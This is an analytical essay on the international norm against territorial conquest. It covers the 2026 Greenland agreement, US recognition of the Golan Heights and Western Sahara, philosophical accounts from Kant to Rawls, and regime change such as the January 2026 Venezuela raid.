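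On 22 September 2026 Trump and the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in New York. In the preamble to the Danish Foreign Ministry's text, *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, the parties reaffirm Denmark's sovereignty and territorial integrity and recognise Greenlanders as a people with the right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base at Pituffik and open defence areas at two other sites, Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. It may propose more areas, but the parties have to agree on the details. Disputes that last 90 days go to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

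The agreement has no end date. It bars states outside NATO from stationing forces on the island, and an independent Greenland would agree to stay in the alliance and take over Denmark's obligations (TimesLIVE, *What to know about signed agreement between Trump, Denmark and Greenland*, 2026). Greenland's parliament approved the deal with 16 votes and seven abstentions (Hindustan Times, *Denmark's parliament unanimously ratifies Greenland security deal with US*). Denmark's parliament followed on 19 November, by 109 votes to none. The agreement takes effect once Denmark and Greenland notify Washington (CBS News, *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*).

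A week after the Danish vote, Trump told reporters that "we got Greenland". Danish officials replied that the island was still part of the kingdom and that the agreement he had signed confirmed it.

Greenland's border has not moved, and Trump signed a text conceding whose territory it is. It is less clear whether the threats gained the United States anything. It got two named sites and influence over foreign investment in sensitive industries, but a 1951 agreement had already given it wide military access, and Denmark might have granted the rest without being threatened. Neither Denmark nor Greenland has claimed that the threats made the agreement void.

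The outcome also doesn't show what held Trump back. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, raised the possibility of retaliatory tariffs, the eight threatened governments issued a joint warning, and an invasion might have destroyed NATO. Any of these could have been enough without the rule, although the rule made it easy for Denmark's supporters to agree on who was in the wrong. The Security Council would not have helped, because the United States has a veto too.

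### Recognising the conquests of friends

Non-recognition works only while governments keep it up, and the United States has abandoned it in two cases. Israel captured the Golan Heights, a plateau in south-western Syria, in the war of 1967 and extended its law there in December 1981. The Security Council, with American support, unanimously declared the measure null and void. On 25 March 2019 Trump recognised Israeli sovereignty over the plateau. Netanyahu said afterwards that a country could keep land it had occupied in a defensive war.

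This goes further than Schwebel's 1970 argument, since Syria had held the Golan since independence and had not seized it unlawfully. An exception for defensive wars would also be easy to abuse, because nearly every government that goes to war says it is defending itself. Other governments have mostly stayed with the 1981 position, and the European Union still denies goods from the Golan the low tariffs it grants Israel.

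Trump recognised Morocco's claim to Western Sahara on 10 December 2020, in a deal under which Morocco resumed relations with Israel. The International Court of Justice had found in 1975 that Morocco's historical links with the territory did not amount to sovereignty, and in 1991 the UN had promised its people a referendum, which never took place. Joe Biden left Trump's decision in place. France endorsed Moroccan sovereignty in 2024, and in 2025 Britain backed Morocco's plan to give the territory autonomy under Moroccan rule.

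The Security Council moved in the same direction on 31 October 2025. In Resolution 2797, which the United States drafted, it took the Moroccan plan as the basis for negotiations and said that genuine autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty could be the "most feasible" solution. Eleven members voted in favour. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and Algeria, which shelters the Sahrawi independence movement, did not vote.

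The resolution does not grant Morocco title, and it still calls for a settlement that provides for self-determination. But it makes Morocco's proposal the starting point, fifty years after its occupation began. The European Union's highest court has been less accommodating, ruling in October 2024 that trade and fishing agreements with Morocco could not cover Western Sahara without the consent of its people.

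Western Sahara was a colony when Morocco entered it, so a government can accept Morocco's claim and still hold that no independent state may lose land by force. Recognition of Israel's claim to the Golan is harder to reconcile with that rule, because the Golan belonged to Syria, a UN member. In both cases, Washington treated recognition as something it could trade or give to a partner. If other governments did the same, a conqueror with useful allies could expect to keep the full value of the land it took.

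### When a violation weakens a norm

Breaking a norm does not necessarily weaken it, and may strengthen it if others are outraged. Political scientists who study the robustness of norms try to identify when violations do weaken them, and one important condition is what the violator says. Two of them, Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, distinguish disputes about whether a norm applies to a case from disputes about whether the norm is right. They find that disputes over application often leave a norm intact or clarify its meaning, while attacks on its validity tend to weaken it.

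In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The court rejected the United States' claim that it was defending El Salvador, but it also reasoned that a state confirms the rule when it excuses its conduct by appealing to an exception.

By this measure, Russia has harmed the norm less than its invasion might suggest. It staged referendums, claimed self-defence and denied that it was at war, and so accepted that it needed an excuse. Trump, by contrast, argued mainly that American security required owning Greenland, though he also said that Greenlanders wanted to join and that the United States had given the island "back" to Denmark after the Second World War. A government that thinks need is a sufficient reason to take territory does not accept the rule. Excuses can weaken the norm too, because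 if everyone accepts transparently false ones, it will only require conquerors to give a reason.

How other states react to a violation matters as much as what the violator says. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, and it lifted them in July 1936, two months after Italy proclaimed victory. By the end of 1938 Britain and France had recognised the conquest. Governments that had hoped to rely on the Covenant concluded that it would not protect them and looked elsewhere. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, by contrast, a US-led coalition drove it out, and for a generation Kuwait was widely cited as evidence that conquest does not benefit the conqueror.

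The violator's strength affects both conditions. Outsiders risk more by punishing a great power, and other states are more likely to copy one. The lawyers Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi therefore think that present violations are more likely to erode the prohibition of annexation than to reinforce it. The challenges come from powerful states, and the United States has lost much of its standing to object because it has itself broken the rules on force. In the May 2026 debate, for example, Latvia and Denmark condemned Russia, Serbia's foreign minister replied that NATO had opened "Pandora's Box" by bombing his country in 1999, and Pakistan's delegate wondered whether the Charter protects all nations equally. None of them argued that conquest should be legal, but several used other states' violations to discount the complaint before them.

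### How far could the damage spread?

Several scholars fear that conquest will return. Fazal argued in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay that a peace deal letting Russia keep Ukrainian land could make conquest normal again. Hathaway and Shapiro, writing in the same magazine that year, were most alarmed by the United States, because it had done the most to build the post-war prohibition and was now threatening its neighbours and allies.

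Schultz is calmer. He identifies three ways a conquest in one place could lead to conquests elsewhere: through power, credibility and norms.

Conquest can lead to more conquest by making the conqueror stronger. Schultz cites research by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues finding that European states that grew through war between 1490 and 1790 were likely to grow again. Smaller states may also join in for a share, as Hungary and Italy did alongside Germany, or a rival may seize land to keep up, as the Soviet Union did in the Baltic in 1940. This assumes a conqueror with large ambitions, because one that wanted a single province may stop once it has it. Schultz regards Russia as the greatest danger, since Putin has questioned whether the other post-Soviet states are legitimate. But hundreds of thousands of Russians have died in the war in Ukraine, which has so far given Russia little that would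 make another war easier.

If the protectors of weak states fail to defend one of them, the loss of credibility may encourage aggression elsewhere. Carter and Abramson support this worry with their finding that territorial claims increase when leading powers are weak or distracted. But Schultz thinks that one case is often a poor guide to another. American reluctance over Ukraine is bad for Europe, but it is weak evidence about whether Washington would defend Guyana, two-thirds of which Venezuela claims. It could even help deter China if it frees American forces for East Asia. Much of the world also never counted on American protection.

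The normative channel worries the lawyers, and there is some experimental evidence for it. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang found that Chinese respondents prompted to think about the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to call force against Taiwan morally justified. This suggests that one invasion can make people in another country more accepting of force, though an opinion in a survey is far from a decision to invade.

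Schultz weighs these dangers against the roughly 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states that have no live or recent dispute. On this view, most governments have no strong desire for conquest that the rule must hold back, and even nationalist ones have a lot to lose. In 2025 he named Hungary as Europe's hardest test, because its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had stoked longing for land that the country lost after the First World War. But Hungary belongs to the European Union and NATO, and a claim on a neighbour would endanger both memberships.

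His percentage is reassuring about how many borders are at risk, but less so about which states might reopen them. In the cases of both Ukraine and Greenland, a very strong state went back on an old settlement. Russia had recognised Ukraine's borders, including Crimea, in a 1997 friendship treaty, and the two countries signed a further border treaty in 2003. In 2013 a researcher would probably have counted their border as settled. The count leaves out Greenland because Denmark and the United States share no land border. Washington had accepted Denmark's position there in 1916, when it bought the Danish West Indies.

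Schultz thinks reopening settled borders would threaten the territorial order more than a worse war in an old dispute such as Kashmir would. He therefore watches China, which has settled its borders with most of its neighbours but has recently enlarged its claims against Bhutan. Some people in China have also suggested reviving old claims to the Russian Far East.

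## Is the rule a shared value or only terms of coexistence?

While borders are peaceful, a truce between rival states looks much like a shared commitment, so restraint alone is not enough to tell which they have. Some theorists have instead asked whether an order of rival states could exist without a rule against conquest.

### The argument from plurality

The case that it could not goes like this:

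1. In a pluralist order, parties with rival ways of life persist side by side, each governing itself.
2. If any of them may conquer any other whenever it can, the strong will absorb the weak, and each conquest will make the next one easier.
3. In the end one ruler is left. Its subjects may keep their customs, but only with its permission, so the pluralist order is over.
4. An order that is to stay pluralist must therefore forbid conquest, whatever else it leaves open.

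States can accept the rule against conquest without agreeing about God, property or democracy. A king and a communist party both want their own state to survive, which would explain how governments that agreed on so little in 1945 could agree on Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The argument also implies that a pluralist order cannot be neutral about every way of life, since it must exclude any that depends on expansion. In 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, filmed its men bulldozing the border between the two countries and claimed authority over Muslims everywhere. Neighbouring states could not have accepted that claim and remained independent.

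Allowing conquest does not have to leave a single conqueror. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. Law allowed conquest for most of that time, yet the surviving states remained independent rivals. Rulers who tried to dominate the continent ran out of money or faced opposing coalitions. An order may need some obstacle to unlimited conquest, but armies can provide one even without a rule against conquest.

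The argument also doesn't justify a ban on all conquest, because states can avoid ending up with one ruler by preventing only the conquests that lead there. The Peace of Utrecht, which ended the War of the Spanish Succession in 1713, followed that idea. It kept the crowns of France and Spain apart to maintain a balance of power, but it also gave Spanish possessions in Italy and the Netherlands to other rulers.

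### The partitions of Poland

In 1772 Poland–Lithuania was one of the largest states in Europe, a recognised kingdom with envoys at other courts, and Russia had guaranteed its territory by treaty four years earlier. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its gains alarmed Austria. Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia would take land from Poland, which was not a party to the war, and Prussia and Austria would take shares too. The three powers agreed that the shares should be equal. Poland lost about 30 per cent of its land and roughly a third of its people, and its parliament ratified the loss the next year while foreign troops were in the capital.

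Prussia was no more reliable. It signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790, refused to help when Russia invaded two years later, and then joined Russia in a second partition in 1793. In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of Poland. In a secret article of 1797 they agreed to suppress the kingdom's name.

Powers can divide a weaker state equally without upsetting the balance between them. Suppose three powers each have a strength of 10 and a fourth state has a strength of 6. If one power takes all of the fourth state, the balance becomes 16 to 10 to 10, and the other two have a reason to fight. If each takes a third, all three have a strength of 12. They are still evenly matched, and the order is no closer to a single ruler, but it has lost a member.

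One can reply that partition was dangerous in the long run. Edmund Burke immediately saw the 1772 partition of Poland as the first great breach in Europe's political system. The historian Paul Schroeder later argued that eighteenth-century governments made lasting cooperation impossible by treating every weaker state as possible compensation. Events partly support this. Prussia, preoccupied with Poland, made peace with revolutionary France in April 1795 and left its allies to fight on. Within fifteen years Napoleon controlled most of the continent. But the coalition that defeated him did not restore an independent Poland in 1815, and for the next century Europe had rival great powers but no independent Polish state.

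Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who taught at Oxford, wrote in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that preserving the society of states has ranked above the independence of any particular member. He held that states form a society when they recognise some common interests and values, regard themselves as bound by common rules and work together in common institutions, such as diplomacy. The great powers regard themselves as the custodians of this society, and in the name of compensation and the balance of power they let the number of European states fall steadily between 1648 and 1815. Bull was describing this ranking, not recommending it. He also thought that every society has to secure some stability of possession, but the partition of Poland shows that a society can do so and still let a whole state be taken.

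The rule of 1945 gives every state a claim to survive, including states whose disappearance would leave the balance of power unchanged. Keeping an order plural does not require giving every state this claim, so the claim needs a separate justification.

Part of the justification is practical. If a rule allowed harmless conquests, somebody would have to decide which ones were harmless. When Poland was partitioned in 1772, the three powers that wanted the land decided. A complete ban takes that decision away from would-be conquerors. Any state that could be the next Poland has good reason to want such a ban, as the governments that met in Cairo in 1964 did. This justification is weakest for the strongest states, which are best able to conquer and which nobody is going to partition.

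### Independence as something owed

Immanuel Kant gave a reason that does not depend on how many states there are. His *Toward Perpetual Peace* appeared in the autumn of 1795, as his own king was completing the third partition of Poland. He wrote that "a state is not, like the ground which it occupies, a piece of property" but a society of people that no one else may command or dispose of. He argued that grafting it onto another state like a branch destroys it as a moral person and treats it as a thing. One of his preliminary articles therefore forbids anyone to acquire an independent state, large or small, by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. Another forbids forcible interference in a state's constitution or government. On this view, dividing Poland was wrong even if Europe remained balanced.

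Kant's list of forbidden ways to acquire a state does not include conquest. Perhaps he thought it unnecessary, since he regarded war itself as a lawless condition that states have a duty to leave, with no judge and only the outcome of the fighting in place of a verdict. He also held that rulers may not acquire states from now on. A ruler who already holds a state, taken when everybody believed this was lawful, may delay restoring its freedom if haste would defeat the purpose, but not forever. The post-1945 rule, by contrast, contains no general duty to give back old conquests.

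Kant valued plurality too. Later in the essay he preferred many separate states, even at the risk of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest, because he expected laws to lose their force as the territory grew and the resulting soulless despotism to end in anarchy. He wanted a federation that left its members independent. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* quotes his description of a compact, close to what the UN Charter promises, in which states protect one another against outside aggression and stay out of one another's internal disagreements.

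The American political theorist Terry Nardin gives the fullest account of how states could share a rule without sharing a goal. In *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983), he distinguishes purposive association, in which members cooperate for a common end, from practical association, in which members with different and even incompatible ends share only rules about how each may pursue its own. An oil cartel is purposive, while the rules that protect ambassadors are practical because they serve enemies and allies alike. Nardin regards international society as fundamentally practical.

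Nardin (2000), in *International pluralism and the rule of law*, contrasts non-instrumental rules of coexistence with instrumental rules, which serve particular ends. Where the rule of law governs relations between states, a state may not coerce others for its own ends, though it may use force within limits to defend itself or others. Conquest is a clear case of such coercion. By this standard, the old rule that victory gave title to territory was an instrument of the strong, even though jurists treated it as law.

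Nardin calls a relationship under rules of coexistence moral, because its members treat one another as ends and not merely as resources. The rule against conquest can thus be more than a term of coexistence, since states can share a value, respect for one another's independence, without agreeing on what independence is for. Robert Jackson, a Canadian scholar in the same tradition as Bull, drew a similar conclusion in *The Global Covenant* (2000). He described the modern society of states as an arrangement that spans civilisations, under which each population can work out its own idea of the good life behind its borders, though he did not think that all those borders were just.

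A critic can accept Nardin's account and still ask why a powerful government should relate to other states through law rather than force. Nardin presents the rule of law as a possible relationship that states realise only in part, and he grants that existing international law also contains instruments of coercion. His method also gives reformers limited help, because he wants critics of international law to appeal only to principles already present in the customs of international society. An opponent of the partition of Poland in 1772 could cite broken treaties, but no settled habit of leaving weak states intact. That habit exists now, and on Nardin's account much of the authority of the rule against conquest depends on governments maintaining it.

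The phrase "terms of coexistence" can also obscure how much a strong state may gain by being the only one that conquers. Whatever keeps it from doing so has to outweigh that gain. The phrase can suggest something like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which more or less enforces itself because no driver gains by being the only one on the wrong side.

### Non-aggression as a condition of toleration

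In *The Law of Peoples*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks which non-liberal societies liberal democracies should accept as equal members of a common order. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that favours one religion in public office and is not a democracy, but consults its people through a hierarchy of representative bodies. He first requires that such a society have no aggressive aims and pursue its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may try to spread its influence, but only in ways compatible with the independence of other societies. He then adds demands about human rights and law that go well beyond the Charter.

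Rawls's condition concerns aims as well as conduct, so a government that holds back only out of fear fails it even if it has never invaded another state. Article 4 of the UN Charter similarly opens membership to "peace-loving" states, but the UN has admitted nearly every applicant and has never expelled a member.

Rawls cares about aims because he wants a particular kind of peace. He contrasts a stable balance of forces, which lasts only until the forces shift, with stability "for the right reasons", in which members keep the rules partly out of allegiance to the rules themselves. He thinks the first can grow into the second. Peoples who honour a common law over time, and visibly intend to, come to trust one another, and what they first accepted as useful becomes an ideal of conduct. He compares this with the slow and at first reluctant acceptance of religious toleration. Catholics and Protestants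 in sixteenth-century Europe put up with each other mainly because neither could win, but their descendants came to think persecution wrong.

Rawls takes his account of such a peace from the French sociologist Raymond Aron, who distinguished peace by power, peace by impotence and peace by satisfaction. Under peace by satisfaction, no state wants to gain territory or rule other populations, whether for resources, to spread its institutions or for the pride of ruling. Rawls argues that constitutional democracies meet these conditions because they can buy what they lack, have no state religion to spread and do not need glory to respect themselves. But he warns that one strong expansionist state is enough to restart the cycle of war and preparation for war.

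Rawls gets some of his result by definition. He speaks of "peoples" because states, in his view, often want territory, empire and prestige, and he classes those that refuse to comply with his law as "outlaw states". This does not show that the actual members of the UN resemble his peoples. His claim about democracies does concern the real world, and Trump's threats over Greenland count against it, since one old democracy threatened to take land from an ally that is also an old democracy. Rawls could answer that he made the claim a matter of degree, with democracies more secure from one another the better they meet conditions such as fair opportunity, a decent distribution of income and public financing of elections. The United States does poorly on several of these. That answer fits his text, but it makes the claim hard to refute.

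### The interest of the satisfied

Aron's word "satisfied" had already been used as an accusation. E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, published *The Twenty Years' Crisis* in 1939, as the order built around the League of Nations collapsed. According to The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*, one error he attacked was the belief that what seemed right to satisfied powers, such as the victors of the First World War, would also seem right to everybody else. Britain and France had the territory they wanted, described the existing distribution as peace, and condemned those who tried to change it. Carr quoted Winston Churchill's remark that the fortunes of the British Empire were "inseparably interwoven with the fortunes of the world". On this view, the rule against conquest serves states that already have the territory they want, and its moral language hides whose interests it protects.

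The history of the 1928 Pact gives Carr's charge considerable support. But Latin American governments asked for the rule decades before the United States accepted it, which fits his charge less well. In February 2022 Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that African states had kept their colonial borders even though they were not satisfied with them. Kenya does have an interest in the principle, because Somalia once claimed part of its territory. Still, the rule appeals to the weak and the dissatisfied as well as to the winners, so it cannot be only a disguise for the winners' interests.

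Times Higher Education's *The Canon* notes that Carr wanted politics to respect justice as well as power, though he doubted that "society of states" described the world as it was. His remedy was peaceful change, in which satisfied powers make concessions before dissatisfied ones resort to force. In the first edition he treated the Munich agreement of September 1938 as the closest recent approximation of this, and he removed the passage after the war. Under the agreement, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, whose government took no part in the talks. Poland and Hungary soon took Czechoslovak territory too. Carr's remedy thus came close to reviving the eighteenth-century practice of keeping peace among strong states by giving them a third party's land.

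Rawls replied to Carr in a footnote. He allowed that the wishful thinking Carr criticized may have helped to bring on the Second World War. But he wanted justice to limit the use of power, not to compromise with it, because power would then decide the terms of the compromise. This is a persuasive statement of what the rule is for, but it doesn't answer Carr's question about who will hold a satisfied power to the limit once it stops being satisfied.

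### Three readings

These positions leave three ways of understanding why governments keep the rule.

If the rule is a modus vivendi, each government keeps it as long as breaking it would do that government too much harm. Prussia made this kind of promise in its 1790 treaty with Poland.

A constitutive rule, by contrast, makes an activity possible, as the rules of chess do. Someone who slides a bishop along a row has moved a piece of wood but has not made a chess move. On this reading, a conqueror gets land, people and taxes but not title, because force cannot produce title in the post-1945 system. Governments that want the benefits of title, such as recognised passports, investors and valid treaties, have a reason to respect the rule other than fear of punishment or moral conviction. An essay published by the Carnegie Council describes law in general this way, as setting limits "grounded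 on neither morality nor interest". However, the rule cannot be constitutive of every system of states, since Europe had one for centuries without it. At most it is constitutive of the present system, which states can change.

On the remaining reading, governments or their citizens believe that taking another people's land is wrong and would refrain even if nobody objected.

| | Modus vivendi | Constitutive rule | Moral commitment |
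|---|---|---|---|
| Why governments leave land alone | Taking it would cost too much | Force would not give them title | They think conquest wrong |
| A state becomes able to take land without penalty | It takes the land it wants | It holds back while it still values recognised title | It holds back |
| Someone conquers a distant country | Others stay out, or bargain over it | Others withhold recognition | Others withhold recognition and will pay something to reverse the conquest |

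Different governments may keep the rule for different reasons, and one government may have several. Its diplomats may care about legal title while its generals care about the military balance. The evidence from distant conquests is mixed. Most governments withheld recognition from Russia's annexations, which would be surprising if the rule were only a truce, but only a minority imposed sanctions. The American decisions to recognize Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights and Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara look more like bargaining.

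### What an excuse proves

In the 1986 case over American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the World Court could not apply the UN Charter directly, because the United States had accepted its jurisdiction with a reservation about disputes under multilateral treaties. The court had to ask whether the ban on force also existed as customary law. Governments often break the ban, so the court had to explain how a custom could survive so many violations.

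In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule does not require perfect compliance, as long as states generally comply and treat departures as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. A government that excuses its conduct by appealing to an exception therefore confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. Although the United States had withdrawn from the proceedings, the court could reject its claim to be defending El Salvador and still count its use of that claim as support for the rule.

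This makes sense for deciding what the law is. No rule could survive if every breach counted against it, and a thief who says that the bicycle was his admits that stealing bicycles is wrong. The reasoning proves much less about what governments value. An excuse shows that the speaker has an audience whose opinion matters, which may be an ally, a court or the speaker's own voters. Excuses are also easy to make. In 1772 Austria justified its share of Poland by medieval rights of the Hungarian crown, and Prussia published historical claims to the land it took. By the court's logic they were confirming that rulers needed a legal title to take a neighbour's provinces, yet further partitions had eliminated the Polish state by 1795.

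A state's excuse for an invasion is better evidence that it accepts the rule against conquest when the excuse limits what the state does next. India said in December 1971 that it was defending itself against Pakistan and helping the Bengalis of East Pakistan, millions of whom had fled to India. Its army left the new state of Bangladesh within about three months of Pakistan's surrender there. Iraq claimed in 1990 that it was supporting an uprising in Kuwait, but it announced the annexation of Kuwait less than a week after invading.

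### Keeping the rule when breaking it is safe

The two readings are easiest to tell apart when a state wants a piece of land, can take and hold it, and expects no serious penalty.

India after the 1971 war comes fairly close. Besides East Pakistan, it had captured about 5,000 square miles across the recognised border with West Pakistan, which it returned under the Simla agreement of July 1972. It kept some smaller gains in Kashmir, where the two countries had never agreed on a border. A government that cared only about strength would have had little reason to treat the two areas differently, since Pakistan was too weak to retake either. The constitutive reading predicts that a state will treat land with a settled title differently from land without one. But India also wanted Pakistan to agree to settle Kashmir bilaterally, and it could offer the captured land in exchange.

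In October 1978 Idi Amin, Uganda's ruler, sent his army into the Kagera Salient, a strip of north-western Tanzania, and announced that he had annexed it. Tanzanian troops drove the Ugandans out, went on to Kampala and overthrew Amin in April 1979. Tanzania could have argued that the exposed salient needed a better border, but it took no land, and its last troops left in 1981. The war had badly strained the country, which was very poor. Its president, Julius Nyerere, had been among the chief advocates of the Cairo declaration on inherited borders, so conviction is a plausible explanation. Prudence is also plausible, because several African governments had already criticised Tanzania's invasion, and annexing land would have lost Nyerere most of the support he had.

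There are also counter-examples. India absorbed Goa and Sikkim when the risk was low, though in both cases it could argue that the rule did not quite apply. Israel kept the Golan Heights, where the border had been an international one. Small seizures are also usually close to safe, since outsiders fought for the victim in only about one case in twelve by Altman's count.

These cases cannot show how a state would behave if it had no reason to worry about any of the others. India in 1972 had to consider the Soviet Union, China and the United States, and Tanzania depended on foreign aid. Apart from the United States during its short nuclear monopoly, hardly any state since 1945 has been strong enough to ignore everyone else, and on the constitutive reading such a state has the least use for other governments' recognition. Even a commitment shared by nearly all members would not settle the matter.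 If Rawls and Aron are right that one strong expansionist is enough, the strongest state's understanding of the rule matters most.

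## Does the rule protect peoples or only states?

Like Kant's essay, post-war law forbids both taking a state and interfering in it by force. Alongside the rule against conquest, states have a duty of non-intervention, which bars them from interfering by coercion in one another's internal affairs. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion over something a state may decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. By that test, the United States had intervened unlawfully when it armed the rebels, but not when it cut off aid to Nicaragua and banned trade.

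These rules protect a country's border and its freedom from foreign control, but not its people from their own government. A government that tortures its opponents breaks human-rights law, but its neighbours gain no right to invade. The rules also don't settle what should happen when a region wants to leave. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia had not violated international law, since states owe the duty to respect territorial integrity to one another. It did not say whether Kosovo had a right to secede.

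Overthrowing a foreign government by force violates the principle of non-intervention and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. But an invader that claims no land does not break the rule against conquest. Since 1945, no coalition has gone to war to restore a government removed in this way, as one did for Kuwait after Iraq annexed it.

### Changing the government and keeping the border

Fazal's argument that the ban on conquest steers strong states toward regime change depends on how she defines state death. *The Return of Conquest?* says a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, so she counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths although no borders changed. She adds that such violations are neither better nor worse for lacking territorial aims. Writing soon after Russia's 2022 invasion, she thought a puppet government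 in Kyiv would gravely harm Ukrainians but would not challenge the norm against conquest as such.

Iraq shows how much an invader can change in a country without redrawing its borders. The invaders of 2003 kept their promise to leave the borders alone, but the American administrator, Paul Bremer, dissolved the Iraqi army, barred senior members of the former ruling party from public jobs and opened most of the economy to foreign owners.

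In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. These numbers fit Fazal's argument but don't prove it, because the United States was already deposing governments in Central America and the Caribbean before 1945, when the ban on conquest was weaker. The high share of covert attempts suggests that the norm of non-intervention influenced at least how the United States wanted to appear, though Washington had other reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding a direct clash with the Soviet Union.

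### Venezuela, January 2026

The United States removed Venezuela's president openly. Early on 3 January 2026, American forces struck military targets in and around Caracas, seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York to face drug-trafficking and weapons charges. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* reports that the operation took less than thirty minutes and cites Venezuelan officials' figure of at least 80 dead. Trump announced the operation on social media and said that the United States would "run" the country until a transition.

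Trump left Maduro's government in place. The vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and Washington backed her over Edmundo González, whom the State Department had called the rightful winner of the 2024 election. According to Seelke's briefing for the US Congress, *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*, Trump reportedly warned Rodríguez of consequences worse than Maduro's if she did not cooperate, and his administration has mainly sought stability and deals over oil and minerals. The United States formally recognised her on 7 March, according to El Espectador's *Maduro, sin inmunidad*. In a Florida lawsuit, her government has claimed head-of-state immunity for her but not for Maduro.

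*Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (The Rio Times, 3 December 2026) reported that Washington wanted a new supreme court and electoral council before any vote. The opposition leader, María Corina Machado, who returned from exile in October, wants an election in 2027.

The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the Security Council that the raid was "a law enforcement operation in furtherance of lawful indictments". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro’s Capture Was Not a Legal “Law Enforcement Operation”* (2026) rejects that label. Police may arrest someone in another country only with that country's consent. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Council asked Israel to make reparation, and the United States supported the resolution. Just Security argues that self-defence doesn't justify the raid either, because drug trafficking is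 a crime and has never counted as an armed attack.

Another possible defence is that the raid served democracy. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) explains that governments have accepted force on this ground only in narrow cases. These require either a coup or a formal election result that the incumbent refuses to carry out, and normally also a mandate from the Security Council or a regional organisation. The Council gave a mandate for Haiti in 1994, to restore an elected president whom the army had overthrown, but neither it nor a regional organisation gave one for Venezuela.

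The law professor Eugene Kontorovich (2026) defends the raid on the basis of consent in *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?*. He argues that force violates a country's political independence only if its government objects, and that the United States recognised González as the head of Venezuela's government. Lawyers usually identify a government by who controls the territory, since otherwise an invader could recognise a friendly exile and claim that exile's consent. Washington also weakened the argument by later recognising Rodríguez, whose claim to office comes from having been Maduro's deputy.

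Governments differed in how openly they objected. At the Security Council on 5 January, Colombia condemned the raid, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, called it a breach of the Charter. Chatham House reports that Britain and several others criticised Maduro's record and affirmed the rule of law in general terms, without calling the operation unlawful. The United States had claimed no territory, so the raid will not appear in any list of conquests, even though a foreign power had removed a country's president and was setting the order of steps towards choosing his successor.

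### Rescue without permission

Non-intervention is hardest to defend when a government is killing its own people. In March 1971 Pakistan's army began a massacre in East Pakistan, and about ten million refugees fled to India. When India invaded in December, the UN General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops. India helped its case by promptly leaving the new state of Bangladesh, but other governments never accepted the invasion as a precedent for humanitarian war.

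Vietnam met a harsher response when it invaded Cambodia in December 1978. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that had ruled Cambodia since 1975, had caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, and had attacked Vietnamese villages. Vietnam took the capital within two weeks. It said it was only responding to the border attacks and credited Cambodian rebels with the overthrow. Most governments saw Vietnam as an expansionist neighbour backed by Moscow, and through the 1980s the General Assembly let the ousted side keep Cambodia's seat. Vietnam had ended the killing, but it installed a new government and kept troops in Cambodia for ten years.

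Tanzania's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 ended a regime under which perhaps 300,000 Ugandans had died. The Security Council did not take up the matter, and many governments soon recognised the new Ugandan leadership. Cold War alignments explain much of the difference from the Cambodian case, though Tanzania had also been attacked first and took no land.

None of the three invaders relied mainly on a right of rescue. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which about 800,000 people died while UN troops stood by, several governments wanted such a right in writing. NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation, and an independent commission called the campaign illegal but legitimate. In 2005 the UN's members adopted the responsibility to protect, under which each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against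 humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so, the others say they are prepared to act together through the Council, case by case.

The responsibility to protect does not permit any single government to invade, and it leaves every permanent member of the Security Council with a veto. The Council invoked the idea when it authorised force to protect Libyan civilians in March 2011. Western aircraft then helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and Russia and China, which had abstained, complained that protection had turned into regime change. They later vetoed a series of resolutions on Syria.

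### Did rescue become an excuse for conquest?

Gilman, Mampilly and Moses argue in the magazine *Noema* that the post-war order contained a fatal conflict between its norm against conquest and its norm for preventing atrocities. In their view, because preventing atrocities can require sending troops across borders, it gave governments a respectable reason for violating the norm against conquest. Putin alleged a genocide by Kyiv when he invaded Ukraine, but they trace this kind of justification to Israel and Rwanda, two states whose identity rests on surviving genocide and whose Western partners tolerated what they did. Israel justifies its presence in Syria partly as protection of the Druze minority. Rwanda backs M23, a rebel movement that says it protects Congolese Tutsi and captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, denies wanting territory.

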